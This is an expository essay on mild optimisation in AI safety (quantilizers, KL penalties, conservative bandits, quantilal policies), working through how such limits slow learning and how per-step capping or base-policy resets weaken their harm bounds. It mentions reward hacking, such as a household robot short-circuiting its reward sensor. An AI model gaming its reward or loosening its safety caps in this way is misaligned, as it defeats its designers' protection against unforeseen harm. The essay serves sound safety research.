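# How much quantilizers and other mild policies slow an agent's learning, and whether competition will erode them

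## Mild policies, exploration and regret

A mild policy is a rule for choosing actions that limits how hard an agent optimises, or how far it departs from behaviour that people already accept. AI safety researchers study such rules because the goal that designers give an agent usually leaves out something they care about, and an agent that maximises that goal can do great damage to whatever they left out. The limit may also slow learning. Agents learn partly by exploration, which means taking actions in order to learn from the results, and a rule that keeps an agent close to familiar behaviour also limits what it can learn about other behaviour. Researchers disagree about how much this slows learning. It is also unclear whether developers who compete to build faster learners would keep using mild policies.

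Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, illustrate the difficulty with a fictional company, Zonlex, which earns a small payment for each click on its website. Its engineers developed the current landing page over years. The manager suspects that another page would earn more and wants a learning algorithm to find it, but Zonlex needs cash and cannot afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any point. The algorithm can learn whether an untried page works only by showing it to visitors in place of the reliable one, which puts revenue at risk. Restricting the algorithm's actions to protect revenue therefore also restricts the data it can collect.

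How much caution slows learning depends on what the agent can observe. If Zonlex could see, after each visitor, what every other page would have earned, caution would barely hurt its performance. Wu and colleagues cite earlier work in which an agent with this information stays close to a default action's earnings and falls essentially no further short of the best action. An agent that sees only the result of its own action doesn't have this advantage. *Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning* (2025) reports a practical version of the problem in recommender systems, the software that picks which products or films to show. A method that guaranteed safety from logged data alone tended to avoid novel actions, even when the existing policy performed poorly, because their value was difficult to estimate. Overestimating that value makes the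 new policy unsafe, while underestimating it makes the policy too cautious.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute introduced the quantilizer in 2015. A quantilizer starts from a base policy, D, that its designers consider acceptable. D is a probability distribution over actions, such as how likely a person would be to take each one. The agent ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the highest-ranked ones that together make up a fraction q of D's probability, and picks among those at random, in proportion to D. A 0.1-quantilizer picks from the top 10%. With q = 1 the agent imitates D, and as q shrinks towards zero it approaches always choosing the highest-scoring action that D ever takes.

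Keeping a fraction q of the probability and scaling it back up to 1 multiplies each surviving action's probability by 1/q. So no action a becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before:

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

Let h(a) be the non-negative harm that action a does. Multiplying both sides by h(a) and summing over all actions shows that if the base policy has expected harm c, the quantilizer has expected harm of at most c/q. Suppose the base policy causes a disaster once in a million decisions, so c = 0.000001, and take q = 0.01. The bound is then 0.0001, or one disaster in ten thousand decisions. The quantilizer reaches that rate only if all the disastrous actions are in its top 1%. A plain maximiser has no comparable bound, since it may choose the one-in-a-million disastrous action with certainty.

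Quantilizers are attractive because nobody has to describe the harm in advance. MIRI's *New paper*, which announces Taylor's workshop paper, adds that among strategies that limit harm with the same cap on probabilities, none earns more expected utility than a quantilizer.

Everything then depends on the base policy. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, splits true performance into an explicit reward, which the agent can see, and an implicit reward, which it cannot. He calls human demonstrations k-adequate if their expected implicit reward is no worse than −k. The idea is that a teacher may leave a requirement out of the written goal as long as they respect it when demonstrating the task. If the implicit reward is never positive, the quantilizer's true performance is at least its expected explicit reward minus k/q.

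The "never positive" condition matters because, without it, hidden benefits can cancel hidden harms in the average. For example, a base policy might have 1% of actions that bring a hidden benefit of 100, another 1% that do hidden harm of 100, and the rest that do neither. Its hidden effects average to zero, but a 0.01-quantilizer could put all its probability on the harmful 1% and lose 100 every time. The c/q bound is still correct because it counts gross harm, which is 1 per decision under this base policy. But someone who had seen only average results would estimate that harm at zero. Carey proves that when hidden rewards can be unboundedly good or bad, pure imitation is the only strategy with any guarantee.

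Repeated choices weaken the bound too. Suppose a disaster requires three particular actions in a row, and the base policy takes each of them 1% of the time. The base policy then produces the sequence once in a million tries, but a 0.01-quantilizer that chooses afresh at each step could take all three actions with certainty. To keep the probability to at most one in ten thousand, 100 times the base policy's rate, it would have to rank whole sequences and sample from the top 1% of those, which is a much harder computation. MIRI lists poor behaviour in repeated games among the known weaknesses of quantilizers, and a learning agent is always in a repeated game of some sort. The GreaterWrong wiki entry *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more a theoretical tool than a design one could build.

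### KL penalties and conservative constraints

KL-penalised policies are the version that developers commonly build. They replace the quantilizer's hard cap with a charge. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of a policy π from D is the average, over the actions π takes, of log(π(a)/D(a)); it is zero when the two agree and grows as π puts weight on actions that D rarely takes. The agent maximises expected reward minus β times this divergence, and the policy that does so has a closed form:

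π(a) ∝ D(a)·exp(reward(a)/β)

The sign ∝ means that one computes the right-hand side for every action and rescales the results to add up to 1. The larger β is, the closer the agent stays to D and the less it pursues reward. (Some papers write η for 1/β.) *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the formula to the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics and to control theory of the 2000s, and notes that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

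Like the quantilizer, the penalty limits harm that the reward fails to measure, but the limit is looser. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the formula can make an action up to exp(1/β) times as likely as it was under the base policy, which is about 22,000 times for β = 0.1. The protection also depends on the base policy. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove that the penalty stops being reliable for an advanced agent when the base policy is a Bayesian prediction of what a trusted policy would do rather than the trusted policy itself. They thought the systems of 2024 were too weak to show the failure precisely, but fine-tuning a language model gave them some evidence that the result is relevant in practice.

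Wu and colleagues' conservative constraint requires that, at every moment, the agent's total reward so far be at least 1 − α times what the default action would have earned. For Zonlex, α = 0.1. Suppose the familiar page earns 50 cents per visitor. Each visitor who sees it then puts the company 5 cents further above the required minimum. An untried page might earn nothing, in which case showing it once uses up 45 cents of that surplus. Until the agent has evidence that the new page earns something, it can therefore show it only once for every nine visitors it sends to the familiar page. Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Conservative UCB, keeps track of the surplus in this way.

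Such a constraint protects only measured reward, so a page that earned well by misleading customers would satisfy it. Quantilizers and KL penalties have the opposite weakness, since neither guarantees anything about Zonlex's revenue next week.

### Regret and its two parts

Zonlex faces a multi-armed bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among a fixed set of actions (arms), receives a noisy reward for the one it chose, and learns nothing about the others. Many tasks involve a longer sequence of actions, such as a game of chess, before they start over. Each such sequence is called an episode, and a bandit is the special case in which every episode lasts one action.

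Regret is the total reward an agent loses compared with some benchmark policy, so a regret figure can't be interpreted without knowing the benchmark. Suppose the familiar page earns 50 cents per visitor on average and the new page 80 cents, and that twenty showings of the new page are enough to tell which is better. An ordinary learner alternates the two pages for 40 visitors and then shows only the new one. Over 1,000 visitors, it earns $26 from the first 40 and $768 from the rest, or $794 in all. The best policy would have earned $800, so the learner's regret against it is $6. Always showing the familiar page would have earned $500, so the learner's regret against that policy is minus $294.

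Regret is usually measured against the best single action. By the usual test, which Wu and colleagues state, an agent is failing to learn unless its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. Many mild policies fail this test for a reason unrelated to learning. Suppose the base policy shows the new page to 10% of visitors, the new page earns more than the familiar one, and each mild policy knows what both pages earn. The quantilizer with q = 0.2 samples from the best 20% of the base policy's choices. Half of that 20% is the new page and half is the familiar page, so the quantilizer shows the new page only half the time, however long it runs.

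| Fully informed policy | Visitors shown the new page | Earnings per visitor | Performance gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy | 100% | $0.80 | $0 |
| Conservative constraint, α = 0.1 | 100% | $0.80 | $0 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 69% | $0.71 | $0.09 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.2 | 50% | $0.65 | $0.15 |
| KL penalty, β = 1 | 13% | $0.54 | $0.26 |
| Base policy | 10% | $0.53 | $0.27 |

The last column shows the performance gap, which is the reward per round that a mild policy gives up even when it has nothing left to learn. The conservative constraint has no gap, because an agent that knows the best page can show it to everyone without ever falling behind the default. For KL penalties, *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) gives a general bound of β·H·log(1/p) on the gap over an episode of H steps, where p is the smallest probability that the base policy gives to any available action.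 In the Zonlex case with β = 0.1, the bound is 23 cents and the true gap is 9 cents. Lowering β toward zero shrinks the bound to zero, but also makes the policy less mild.

Regret also includes what the agent loses while learning. Suppose the 0.2-quantilizer follows the base policy until it has shown the new page 20 times. That takes about 200 visitors, compared with 40 for the ordinary learner. It earns $106 from them and $520 from the other 800, for a total of $626 and a regret of $174 against the best policy. The performance gap accounts for $150 of the regret, and the remaining $24 is lost during learning. The ordinary learner lost $6 during learning, so the learning cost of mildness is $18, or 160 visitors if measured in time.

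If the same agents run for 10,000 visitors, the quantilizer's regret rises to $1,524, of which $1,500 is performance gap, while the learning cost is still $18. Treating the whole regret as the cost of slow learning would overstate that cost more than eighty times over, and counting only the $18 would leave out nearly all of the cost of mildness. The learning cost can also be larger than the performance gap. If the base policy shows the new page to one visitor in a thousand and q = 0.001, the informed quantilizer shows it to everybody, so the performance gap is zero. But collecting twenty showings at the base policy's rate takes some 20,000 visitors and forgoes about $6,000.

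More data, or better use of it, can shrink the loss per round from learning towards zero, but only a looser limit or a better base policy shrinks the performance gap.

Theorems about KL penalties often measure regret against a benchmark that hides how much reward a mild policy gives up. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (Ji, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares the learner with the best KL-penalised policy and counts the penalty as part of the score. An identity in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) shows that this regret equals β times the divergence of the learner's policy from the best KL-penalised one. The regret is therefore zero once the two policies match, however much reward the penalised policy gives up. In the table's row for β = 1, an agent with zero regret on this measure still forgoes 26 cents per visitor, about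 a third of what the best policy overall earns. Ji and colleagues caution that an algorithm with very low regret on the penalised measure might not do well on the ordinary one.

### Mild goals and mild exploration

The quantilizer in the example had both a mild goal and mild exploration, which are separate choices. A mild goal limits the policy that the agent settles on, and mild exploration limits the actions it may take while it gathers evidence.

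Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, study an agent that has a mild goal but explores without restraint. Some states in its world report a falsely high reward, as when a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. The agent wanders at random until it has visited every state, then picks at random among the states whose observed reward exceeds a threshold, and stays there. If at most 0.1% of states are corrupt, its average regret per step, measured in true reward against a policy that knows everything, is at most about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. More time does not improve that bound, so it serves as a ceiling on the performance gap. Under the same conditions, agents that maximised reward had regret close to 1. A mild agent can therefore earn less observed reward than a maximiser but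 much more true reward, so the cents in the Zonlex table are a real loss only if Zonlex cares about nothing else.

Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent can always reach any state from any other, which makes the random wandering harmless. In a world with traps, states from which the lost value can never be recovered, the agent could enter one long before its mild goal affected its actions.

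Conservative constraints reverse this pairing, with mild exploration but no limit on choosing the best action in the end. An agent can also explore within a mild limit while using all the room the limit allows. If the 0.2-quantilizer ranks the untried page first until there is evidence against it, it shows the page to half its visitors from the start. The page then gets its twenty showings after about 40 visitors, as fast as with the ordinary learner, and no action ever becomes more than five times as likely as under the base policy. This removes the slowdown in learning, but the performance gap stays at 15 cents. The algorithm of Ji and colleagues is similar. It adds a bonus to the estimated reward of actions it has seldom taken and feeds the result into the KL formula, so even its experiments come from a mild policy.

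How much optimism helps a quantilizer explore depends on how far its cap lets it depart from the base policy. If the base policy never takes the good action, the quantilizer will never try it, however optimistic it is. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) uses data from a safe policy to set how far a new policy's behaviour may change.

Theorists hold four views of how mildness hinders learning, partly because they restrict different things. On one view, mildness makes learning slow because an agent tied to its base policy may wait a very long time for a good action to turn up by chance. Work on conservative constraints describes a one-time loss early in learning. Results on KL penalties suggest that a modest goal is easier to learn than an ambitious one. Where mistakes cannot be undone, some theorists would have the agent ask a mentor, a person or trusted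 policy that can choose or show an action, and would measure the burden largely by how often the agent asks for help. Whether competition will erode these limits is a separate question, because a developer may drop a limit that hinders learning only slightly if rivals have already dropped theirs, and may keep one that hinders it a lot if customers or regulators insist on it.

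## The case that mildness makes learning slow

A quantilizer is safe because it can't make any action much more likely than the base policy does. The argument that mildness slows learning starts from the fact that this limit also prevents the agent from making a discovery much more likely.

### A limit on discovery

Consider an agent that acts in episodes, and treat a whole way of playing an episode as a single action, as Carey does for tasks with many steps. Suppose that some outcome, such as solving a puzzle, has probability p in each episode under the base policy. Multiplying both sides of the quantilizer's cap, Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q, by the chance that action a produces the outcome, and summing over all actions, gives

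probability that the quantilizer produces the outcome ≤ p/q

The agent may change its ranking of actions after every episode, but an event's chance per episode stays limited to at most p/q as long as q and the base policy stay the same. The event therefore takes at least q/p episodes, on average, to happen once. Carey uses the limit to bound harm. The bound on discovery is a corollary derived here, not a theorem from his paper.

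If p is one in a million and q = 0.01, the quantilizer produces the outcome at most once in 10,000 episodes on average, and has at most a 10% chance of producing it in the first 1,000. These numbers are the same as in the earlier example of a rare disaster, because the cap applies equally to harms and discoveries.

A wait of q/p episodes is also the best case, because it requires the agent to place the right actions in its top fraction q before it has ever seen them succeed. An agent that ranks actions at random in each episode waits about 1/p episodes, the same as the base policy. An agent that ranks the right actions below its cut-off and never revises the ranking never tries them.

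For wholly new behaviour, p is zero and no value of q helps. Carey proves that a strategy with any chance of taking an action the base policy never takes has no performance guarantee if hidden harms can be unlimited. Designers who want the guarantee therefore have to give up discovering wholly new behaviour.

### A lock with twenty steps

An invented example shows how large the slowdown can be. A lock opens after 20 correct choices in a row, each between left and right, and the base policy flips a fair coin for each choice. Only one of the 2²⁰ (1,048,576) possible sequences opens the lock, so the base policy needs about 1,050,000 attempts on average. A 0.01-quantilizer over whole episodes needs at least about 10,500 attempts.

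Now suppose the lock stops at the first wrong choice, so the agent knows where it went wrong. A learner that is free to test one step at a time keeps the choices that worked and switches the one that failed. Each failure settles at least one step, so the learner fails at most 20 times and opens the lock by the 21st attempt. It needs 11 attempts on average, because half its guesses are right the first time.

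The quantilizer sees the same failures but can make only limited use of them. Once it knows the first six steps, it can play them every time, because one sequence in 64 begins with them, enough to fill its top 1%. Only one in 128 begins with the right seven steps, which is less than 1%, so it can't always play all seven. To learn the last step it has to get the first 19 right, which the cap allows at most once in about 5,200 attempts. Even if someone told it the whole combination, it would open the lock only once in about 10,500 attempts.

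One can also count in bits, where one bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options. Opening the lock takes 20 bits. A quantilizer supplies at most log₂(1/q) bits of selection, which is 6.6 for q = 0.01, and the other 13.4 must come from luck. An agent that draws 100 sequences from the base policy and carries out only the most promising one has the same cap, which shows where the factor of 100 comes from. Halving q adds one bit, which halves the shortest possible wait and doubles the ceiling on harm.

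KL penalties impose a softer version of this limit. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, a penalised agent can make a sequence at most exp(1/β) times as likely as it is under the base policy. With β = 1 that factor is 2.7, and opening the lock takes at least 386,000 attempts on average. With β = 0.1 the minimum falls to 48. The agent comes close to these minimums only if it already suspects which sequence is right. If it expects the same reward from every sequence, it follows the base policy until it has seen a reward.

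Part of the slowness comes from the base policy. Everitt and colleagues allow their agent to wander at random without restriction, which in the lock would take about a million attempts to reach the open state. Free exploration is fast here only if the agent uses what it has already learned to direct it, and the whole-episode cap hinders this.

### Slow discovery and the performance gap

The limit that slows a quantilizer's discovery of a good behaviour also lowers its performance after it has finished learning, and the two effects are easy to confuse. Suppose that a good behaviour has probability p = 0.001 under the base policy and earns 0.2 more per round than anything else, and take q = 0.01. The quantilizer may then wait as few as 10 rounds on average before first trying the behaviour. But even with full knowledge of the rewards, it chooses the behaviour at most 10% of the time. It therefore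 gives up the extra 0.2 in at least 90% of rounds, and so loses at least 0.18 per round on average, or 180 over 1,000 rounds, compared with always choosing the good behaviour.

Slow learning reduces the agent's earnings by less than the performance gap does, even if the agent explores badly. If it follows the base policy until it finds the good behaviour, it waits about 1,000 rounds. A fully informed quantilizer would have earned about 0.02 more per round during that time, so the agent loses about 20 in total. The performance gap continues after that, reducing earnings by 180 in every further 1,000 rounds.

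The ratio p/q determines the smallest possible value of both losses. When p is at least q, a fully informed quantilizer can take the good behaviour every time, and the bound sets no minimum wait. When p is smaller than q, the cap delays discovery and also prevents the agent from fully using what it discovers. Much of what looks like slow learning in the lock example is therefore an inability to act on knowledge. If the lock marked each of the 20 choices right or wrong, one attempt would reveal the combination. The 0.01-quantilizer would then have nothing left to learn, but it would still open the lock only once in about 10,500 attempts.

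The waiting time is a serious drawback in itself when one success is enough. An agent that searches for a mathematical proof or a useful molecule has to find it only once, because people can then use the result without the agent. The performance gap hardly matters after the discovery, so the delay before it is nearly the only drawback of mildness in such work.

### Quantilizing each step, and resetting the base policy

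Designers could apply the cap to each step instead of to the whole episode. Each choice is then at most 1/q times as likely as under the base policy. These factors multiply, so a sequence of H steps can become up to (1/q)^H times as likely. With q = 0.5, which sounds very mild, the factor over 20 steps is 2²⁰, just enough to open the lock every time. The base policy makes the correct choice half the time at each step, so the cap lets the agent always make it, and the agent learns the combination within 21 attempts.

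The harm bound weakens by the same factor. A disaster that the base policy causes once in a million episodes could now happen in every episode. The table shows how each way of applying the cap changes both limits.

| Rule | Largest increase in a sequence's probability | Fewest attempts per opening of the lock, on average | Ceiling on a disaster that the base policy causes once in a million episodes |
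|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 1 | 1,048,576 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Whole episode, q = 0.5 | 2 | 524,288 | 1 in 500,000 |
| Each step, q = 0.9 | 8.2 | about 127,500 | 1 in 122,000 |
| Whole episode, q = 0.01 | 100 | about 10,500 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Each step, q = 0.5 | 1,048,576 | 1 | none |

To keep the factor at 100, designers would have to set q at about 0.79 per step for a 20-step task and 0.98 for a 200-step task. A value of q that strictly limits the factor in a short task can therefore put almost no limit on it in a long one.

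Actual harm may be lower than the ceiling, however. A quantilizer raises the probability of sequences that score well, so a disaster becomes more likely only if it scores well itself or accompanies something that does. Step-by-step quantilizing certainly speeds up the search for the lock's combination, while the disaster may never happen. But designers used a quantilizer because they could not tell which high-scoring actions would do harm.

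Resetting the base policy loosens the cap in the same way over a longer period. Suppose developers build a quantilizer, use its behaviour as the new base policy and quantilize again. After k rounds, an action can be up to (1/q)^k times as likely as under the original base policy. With q = 0.01, three rounds allow up to 19.9 bits, almost enough for the lock.

Developers could open the lock quickly by resetting the base policy each time the agent worked out six more steps, so that every sequence in the new base policy began with all the steps found so far. Three resets are enough, and the lock opens within 21 attempts, as fast as it does for the unrestricted learner. None of the agent's four policies makes any sequence more than 100 times as likely as its own base policy does, yet the last one opens the lock about a million times as often as the original base policy.

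Resets are safer than a smaller q only if developers check each new base policy before accepting it, and checking directly for rare harms is slow. To show with 95% confidence that a policy causes a disaster in fewer than one episode in a million, they would need about three million disaster-free episodes. In the lock example, that is many more attempts than the resets saved. Testing in simulation might be fast enough to make resets worthwhile, but only if the simulation includes the disaster.

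### Quantilal policies

Capping whole episodes is also difficult in practice, because the number of possible sequences grows so fast with their length. A lock with 40 steps has about a trillion. Quantilal policies avoid the need to rank every sequence when the task is modeled as a Markov decision process. Such a model consists of states, such as positions in a maze, and the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and the agent's action.

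A quantilal policy limits how much more time the agent spends in any state than the base policy would. Let Z_π(s) be the share of time that policy π spends in state s, with later steps counting for less, and let Z_D(s) be the same share for the base policy. The quantilal policy maximises

average reward − w · max over s of Z_π(s)/Z_D(s)

where w is a price that designers put on departures from the base policy.

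The penalty comes from a worst-case calculation. Each state carries some unknown, nonnegative harm, and the base policy's average harm is at most one unit. The agent's average harm is the sum of each state's harm times the share of time the agent spends there. It can't exceed the base policy's average harm multiplied by the largest ratio in the formula. An adversary could reach that maximum by placing all the harm in the state with the largest ratio, so the penalty is exactly the worst case. An agent that follows the base policy has a ratio of 1 everywhere, so the quantilal policy's guaranteed value is never lower than the base policy's average reward minus w.

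In this version, if the weight on later steps falls by a constant factor per step, some quantilal policy depends only on the current state, and an algorithm can find it in time polynomial in the size of the problem. Quantilizing over a long task is then not much harder in principle than finding an ordinary optimal policy, although a quantilal policy may have to randomise and an optimal policy doesn't need to.

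The calculation assumes that harm adds up state by state. A disaster that requires three particular actions in a row breaks this assumption unless each state's description includes the agent's recent actions. Designers can add those actions, but recording each extra choice between two actions can double the number of states. Designers also have to know which combinations of actions might matter, though not which ones are harmful.

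The theory of quantilal policies assumes that the agent already knows the transition probabilities and the rewards, so it describes a performance gap and gives no learning time. In the lock example, opening the lock every time raises the ratio for the open state to about a million, which is worthwhile only if w is below about a millionth of the reward for opening it. An agent that didn't know the combination would also have to find it, under whatever limits its designers put on exploration.

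### A cautious agent that never finds out

In the lock, a mild agent learns slowly, but some cautious agents never learn. *Evolving Robustness-Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (Song, Wang and Zhou, 2026) studies agents that are pessimistic about whatever they don't know. Such an agent assigns probabilities to different hypotheses about how its environment works, then judges each action by a low quantile, α, of the action's possible values. With α = 0.1, it uses a value that it thinks the action has about a 90% chance of matching or beating. This quantile applies to the agent's beliefs, whereas a quantilizer's q is a fraction of the base policy's actions.

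In their example, the agent starts in a state where a safe action pays a reward of c per step and changes nothing. An exploratory action pays nothing and moves the agent to one of two new states, depending on whether the environment is good or bad. There the agent can keep collecting c or take a gamble that pays nothing at first, then 1 per step forever in the good environment or 0 forever in the bad one. The agent knows all this except which environment it is in.

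Suppose the agent thinks the environment is good with probability 0.8, c = 0.5, and each step counts 10% less than the one before. (These values are chosen here for illustration.) Staying safe forever is worth 5. Exploring and then gambling in the good environment is worth 8.1. In the bad environment, exploring is worth 4.5, because the agent can go back to collecting c in the new state. Exploration therefore offers an 80% chance of gaining 3.1 and a 20% chance of losing 0.5.

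An agent with α = 0.1 turns this down. It thinks there is a 20% chance that the gamble pays nothing, so it values the gamble at zero. It expects to keep collecting c after exploring, and it values exploration at 4.5, less than the 5 it expects from the safe action. It learns nothing from the safe action, so its beliefs don't change and it makes the same choice at every later step.

Song and colleagues prove that this happens whenever α is no larger than the probability of the bad environment and c is less than γ², where γ is the weight on each step relative to the one before (0.9 in the example). If the environment is in fact good, the agent's regret after T steps, measured against the best policy for that environment, is

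R_T = T(γ² − c)/(1 − γ)

With the numbers above, this is 3.1 × T. The 3.1 added at each step is the full future value the agent loses by sticking to its policy, not just the reward lost in that step. Regret that grows in proportion to T means the agent never gets closer to the best policy.

They call this a self-confirming trap. The agent stays because of how it evaluates its options, not because it cannot escape. It could explore at any step and would lose only half a unit of reward if it turned out to be wrong.

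The theorem doesn't directly cover quantilizers, but a similar failure is easy to construct. Suppose the base policy takes an informative action 10% of the time, and a 0.2-quantilizer ranks that action last because its outcome is uncertain. The quantilizer fills its top 20% with other actions and never takes this one. It would therefore be worse than the base policy at learning what the action reveals, even though it stays within its cap. A KL-penalised agent can't drop the action completely, but with rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, it might take the action as rarely as once in about 198,000 rounds.

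A fixed quantile does less damage where the agent keeps collecting data. Song and colleagues show that, for a policy the agent keeps following, the shift caused by pessimism shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of observations. In the example, the agent collects no data about the exploratory action, so its pessimism about that action never shrinks.

Their remedy is to make the agent less pessimistic as it learns, especially about actions it has seldom tried. Each time the agent updates its plan, it sets a separate quantile for every action in every state:

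α = max{1 − δ·r·ln(2k)/√k, α_min}

Here k counts the plans so far, and r is how often the agent has taken this action compared with the average. Designers set the minimum α_min and the constant δ, which controls how cautious the agent is early on. With δ = 1 and a low minimum, the agent's tenth plan values an action it has taken about as often as average at about the 5th percentile of the action's possible value. By the hundredth plan, the agent uses the 47th percentile for such an action and the 95th for one tried a tenth as often as average. At the 95th percentile, uncertainty raises the action's estimated value, so the agent tries it.

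Song and colleagues prove that this agent's regret grows roughly as √T, measured against the best policy for the true environment and averaged over the agent's initial beliefs. The average loss per step therefore falls towards zero. Early caution still increases regret, by a term proportional to δ√T, but it no longer stops the agent from learning. The proof covers environments with a finite number of states and actions.

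Their simulations showed both the trap and cases where caution helped. In RiverSwim, a standard test in which an agent has to cross a chain of states to reach a large reward, an agent with α fixed at 0.1 mostly stayed near the start of a six-state chain, earning the small reward available there, about 0.005 per step. In a ten-state chain, agents with α fixed at 0.1, 0.3 and even 0.5, the middle of the range of beliefs, all stayed near the start, and their regret grew almost linearly. The agent with the adjustable quantile reached the far end more often. It also had less regret than a common method that draws one possible environment at random from the agent's beliefs and acts as if it were true.

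Caution reduced regret in a version of FrozenLake, a grid where the agent must avoid holes. A shortcut dropped the agent into a hole either 70% or 90% of the time, and the agent then had only a 20% chance of getting out at each step. The agents with fixed quantiles avoided the shortcut and had less regret than the random-draw method, which sometimes overestimated the chance of getting through safely. An α of 0.3 generally did better than 0.5, but 0.1 could do worse than 0.3. Limits on exploration can therefore speed up learning when most experiments go badly, because an agent in a hole loses time as well as reward.

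### When the argument applies

The argument from discovery depends on good behaviour being rare under the base policy, and small improvements in that policy can greatly shorten the minimum wait. If the base policy gets each step of the lock right 70% of the time instead of 50%, its chance of opening the lock rises to 0.08%, and the minimum wait for a 0.01-quantilizer falls from about 10,500 attempts to about 13. Above roughly 79% per step, the bound sets no minimum. The lock is also an extreme case because it has only one solution. Most practical tasks have many, and p is their combined probability.

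Long tasks, by contrast, can make a quantilizer learn slowly. A base policy that gets each of 200 steps right 95% of the time completes the task about once in 28,000 attempts, so a 0.01-quantilizer needs at least 285 attempts on average to succeed once. With 90% accuracy per step, the quantilizer needs about 14 million. Lower bounds for language-model training have a similar form, with the coverage coefficient in place of 1/p.

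In practice designers may also have only a sample of the base policy's behaviour. Carey built his quantilizers from recorded demonstrations, including 380 games of video pinball. A technique that players used once in 1,000 games would be missing from a record of that size about 68% of the time. The quantilizer then could not pick it as one of the best demonstrations, however loose its cap.

The argument also requires that the agent can't use feedback on partial progress. An agent that can see its failures and is allowed to change one step at a time needs at most 21 attempts. Designers can allow this by quantilizing each step or resetting the base policy, but both weaken the protection against unforeseen harm. They can avoid this trade-off only if they know something about where harm could occur. If they knew that 14 of the lock's steps were harmless whatever the agent chose, they could exempt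 those steps and cap only the other six, which need 6 bits. A 0.01-quantilizer that had learned the combination could then open the lock every time.

When harms have a known limit, slower learning may bring no benefit. *When to use quantilization* considers tasks in which actions can be much better than they look but only slightly worse, and concludes that one might as well always take the highest-scoring action. Carey's theorems support this, since in that setting either imitation or plain maximisation gives a better worst-case guarantee than a quantilizer between the two. A designer who chose the quantilizer would therefore get both slower discovery and a weaker guarantee.

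## The case that the cost is a one-time charge

Under a conservative constraint, the agent has to hold back only until it has accumulated enough reward to offset any losses from its experiments, so there is no lasting performance gap. Wu and colleagues proved that in simple problems this delay reduces the agent's total reward by a nearly fixed amount, however long it runs afterwards.

### Saving up for experiments

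Wu and colleagues call the agent's surplus over the required minimum its budget. If the default action earns μ₀ per round on average, each round the agent takes it adds an average of αμ₀ to the budget, and an action that earns less than (1 − α)μ₀ reduces the budget.

Their algorithm, Conservative UCB, builds on a standard bandit method called UCB, for "upper confidence bound". For each alternative to the default, the algorithm keeps a range that very probably contains the action's true average reward, and the range narrows as evidence comes in. In every round it does the following:

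1. It picks the action whose range has the highest top end. This is either an action that has done well or one it has seldom tried.
2. It works out what the budget would be after playing that action, under pessimistic assumptions. Every alternative, past or proposed, counts at the bottom end of its current range, though never below zero.
3. If this pessimistic budget is zero or more, it plays the action.
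4. Otherwise it plays the default, which adds αμ₀.

The second step revalues old experiments using new evidence. Suppose Zonlex's familiar page earns 50 cents per visitor, α is 0.1, and the algorithm has shown the familiar page 180 times and a new page 20 times. If it still had to assume that the new page earns nothing, the budget would be zero. But if the 20 showings put the bottom of the new page's range at 30 cents, the same history leaves a budget of $6. Each further showing uses up at most 15 cents, so the algorithm can show the new page 40 more times in a row. Once the bottom of the range passes 45 cents, showing the new page adds to the budget and the constraint no longer limits the algorithm.

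### The size of the charge

With high probability, the algorithm's regret against the best single action is

O(√(nKL) + KL/(αμ₀))

Here n is the number of rounds, K is the number of alternatives to the default, and L grows only with the logarithm of n. The O notation leaves out constant multipliers. Ordinary UCB has regret of order √(nKL), so the second term is the extra regret from being conservative.

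The loss from protecting the default hardly grows over time because the algorithm stops trying bad actions. If an action earns Δ less per round than the best one, the algorithm tries it at most about 4L/Δ² times before the action's range shows that it is worse. Those trials therefore lose at most an amount of order L/Δ in total. The algorithm makes up for these losses by playing the default, which covers αμ₀ per round, so it needs only a limited number of default rounds. Each of those rounds loses Δ₀, the difference between the best action and the default. A company whose default is already close to the best therefore loses little by protecting it, even with a small α.

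Calling the charge "one-time" is a slight simplification, because L grows with the number of rounds. With ten alternatives and 99% confidence, the simpler of Wu and colleagues' two formulas for L gives 97 for a million rounds and 138 for a billion. A run a thousand times longer raises the charge by 43%, while ordinary regret rises about 38-fold.

Zonlex could also follow a simpler plan, which Wu and colleagues call BudgetFirst. The plan shows only the familiar page until the budget could cover the worst regret that ordinary UCB might incur over the whole period, and then runs UCB without restriction. If that worst regret is 5,000 and αμ₀ is 0.05, the plan must show the familiar page for 100,000 rounds before the first experiment. The wait multiplies worst-case regret by about 1/(αμ₀), or 20, and it grows with the planning horizon. Conservative UCB avoids the long wait by experimenting whenever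 the budget accumulated so far allows it.

No algorithm can avoid the charge altogether. Wu and colleagues show that any algorithm that satisfies the constraint has, in some problem, an expected regret of at least

max{K/((16e + 8)αμ₀), √(Kn)/√(16e + 8)}

where e is about 2.718, so 16e + 8 is about 51.5. Take K = 10, μ₀ = 0.5 and n = 1,000,000. At α = 0.1 the first term is about 4 and the second about 441. The minimum is then 441, which comes from the difficulty of learning and has nothing to do with caution. At α = 0.0001 the first term is about 3,884 and the second is still 441, so the constraint determines the minimum. The two terms are equal near α = 0.0009. In this example, then, the constraint raises the minimum only if the company refuses to risk even a tenth of one percent of its revenue.

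At α = 0.0001, the agent is allowed to fall only 50 units of reward behind the default over a million rounds. That allows about 100 trials of actions that earn nothing, or ten for each alternative. The theorem assumes that individual rewards have a standard deviation of 1, so an average of ten trials is typically off by about 0.3, which is too much to tell a good action from a mediocre one.

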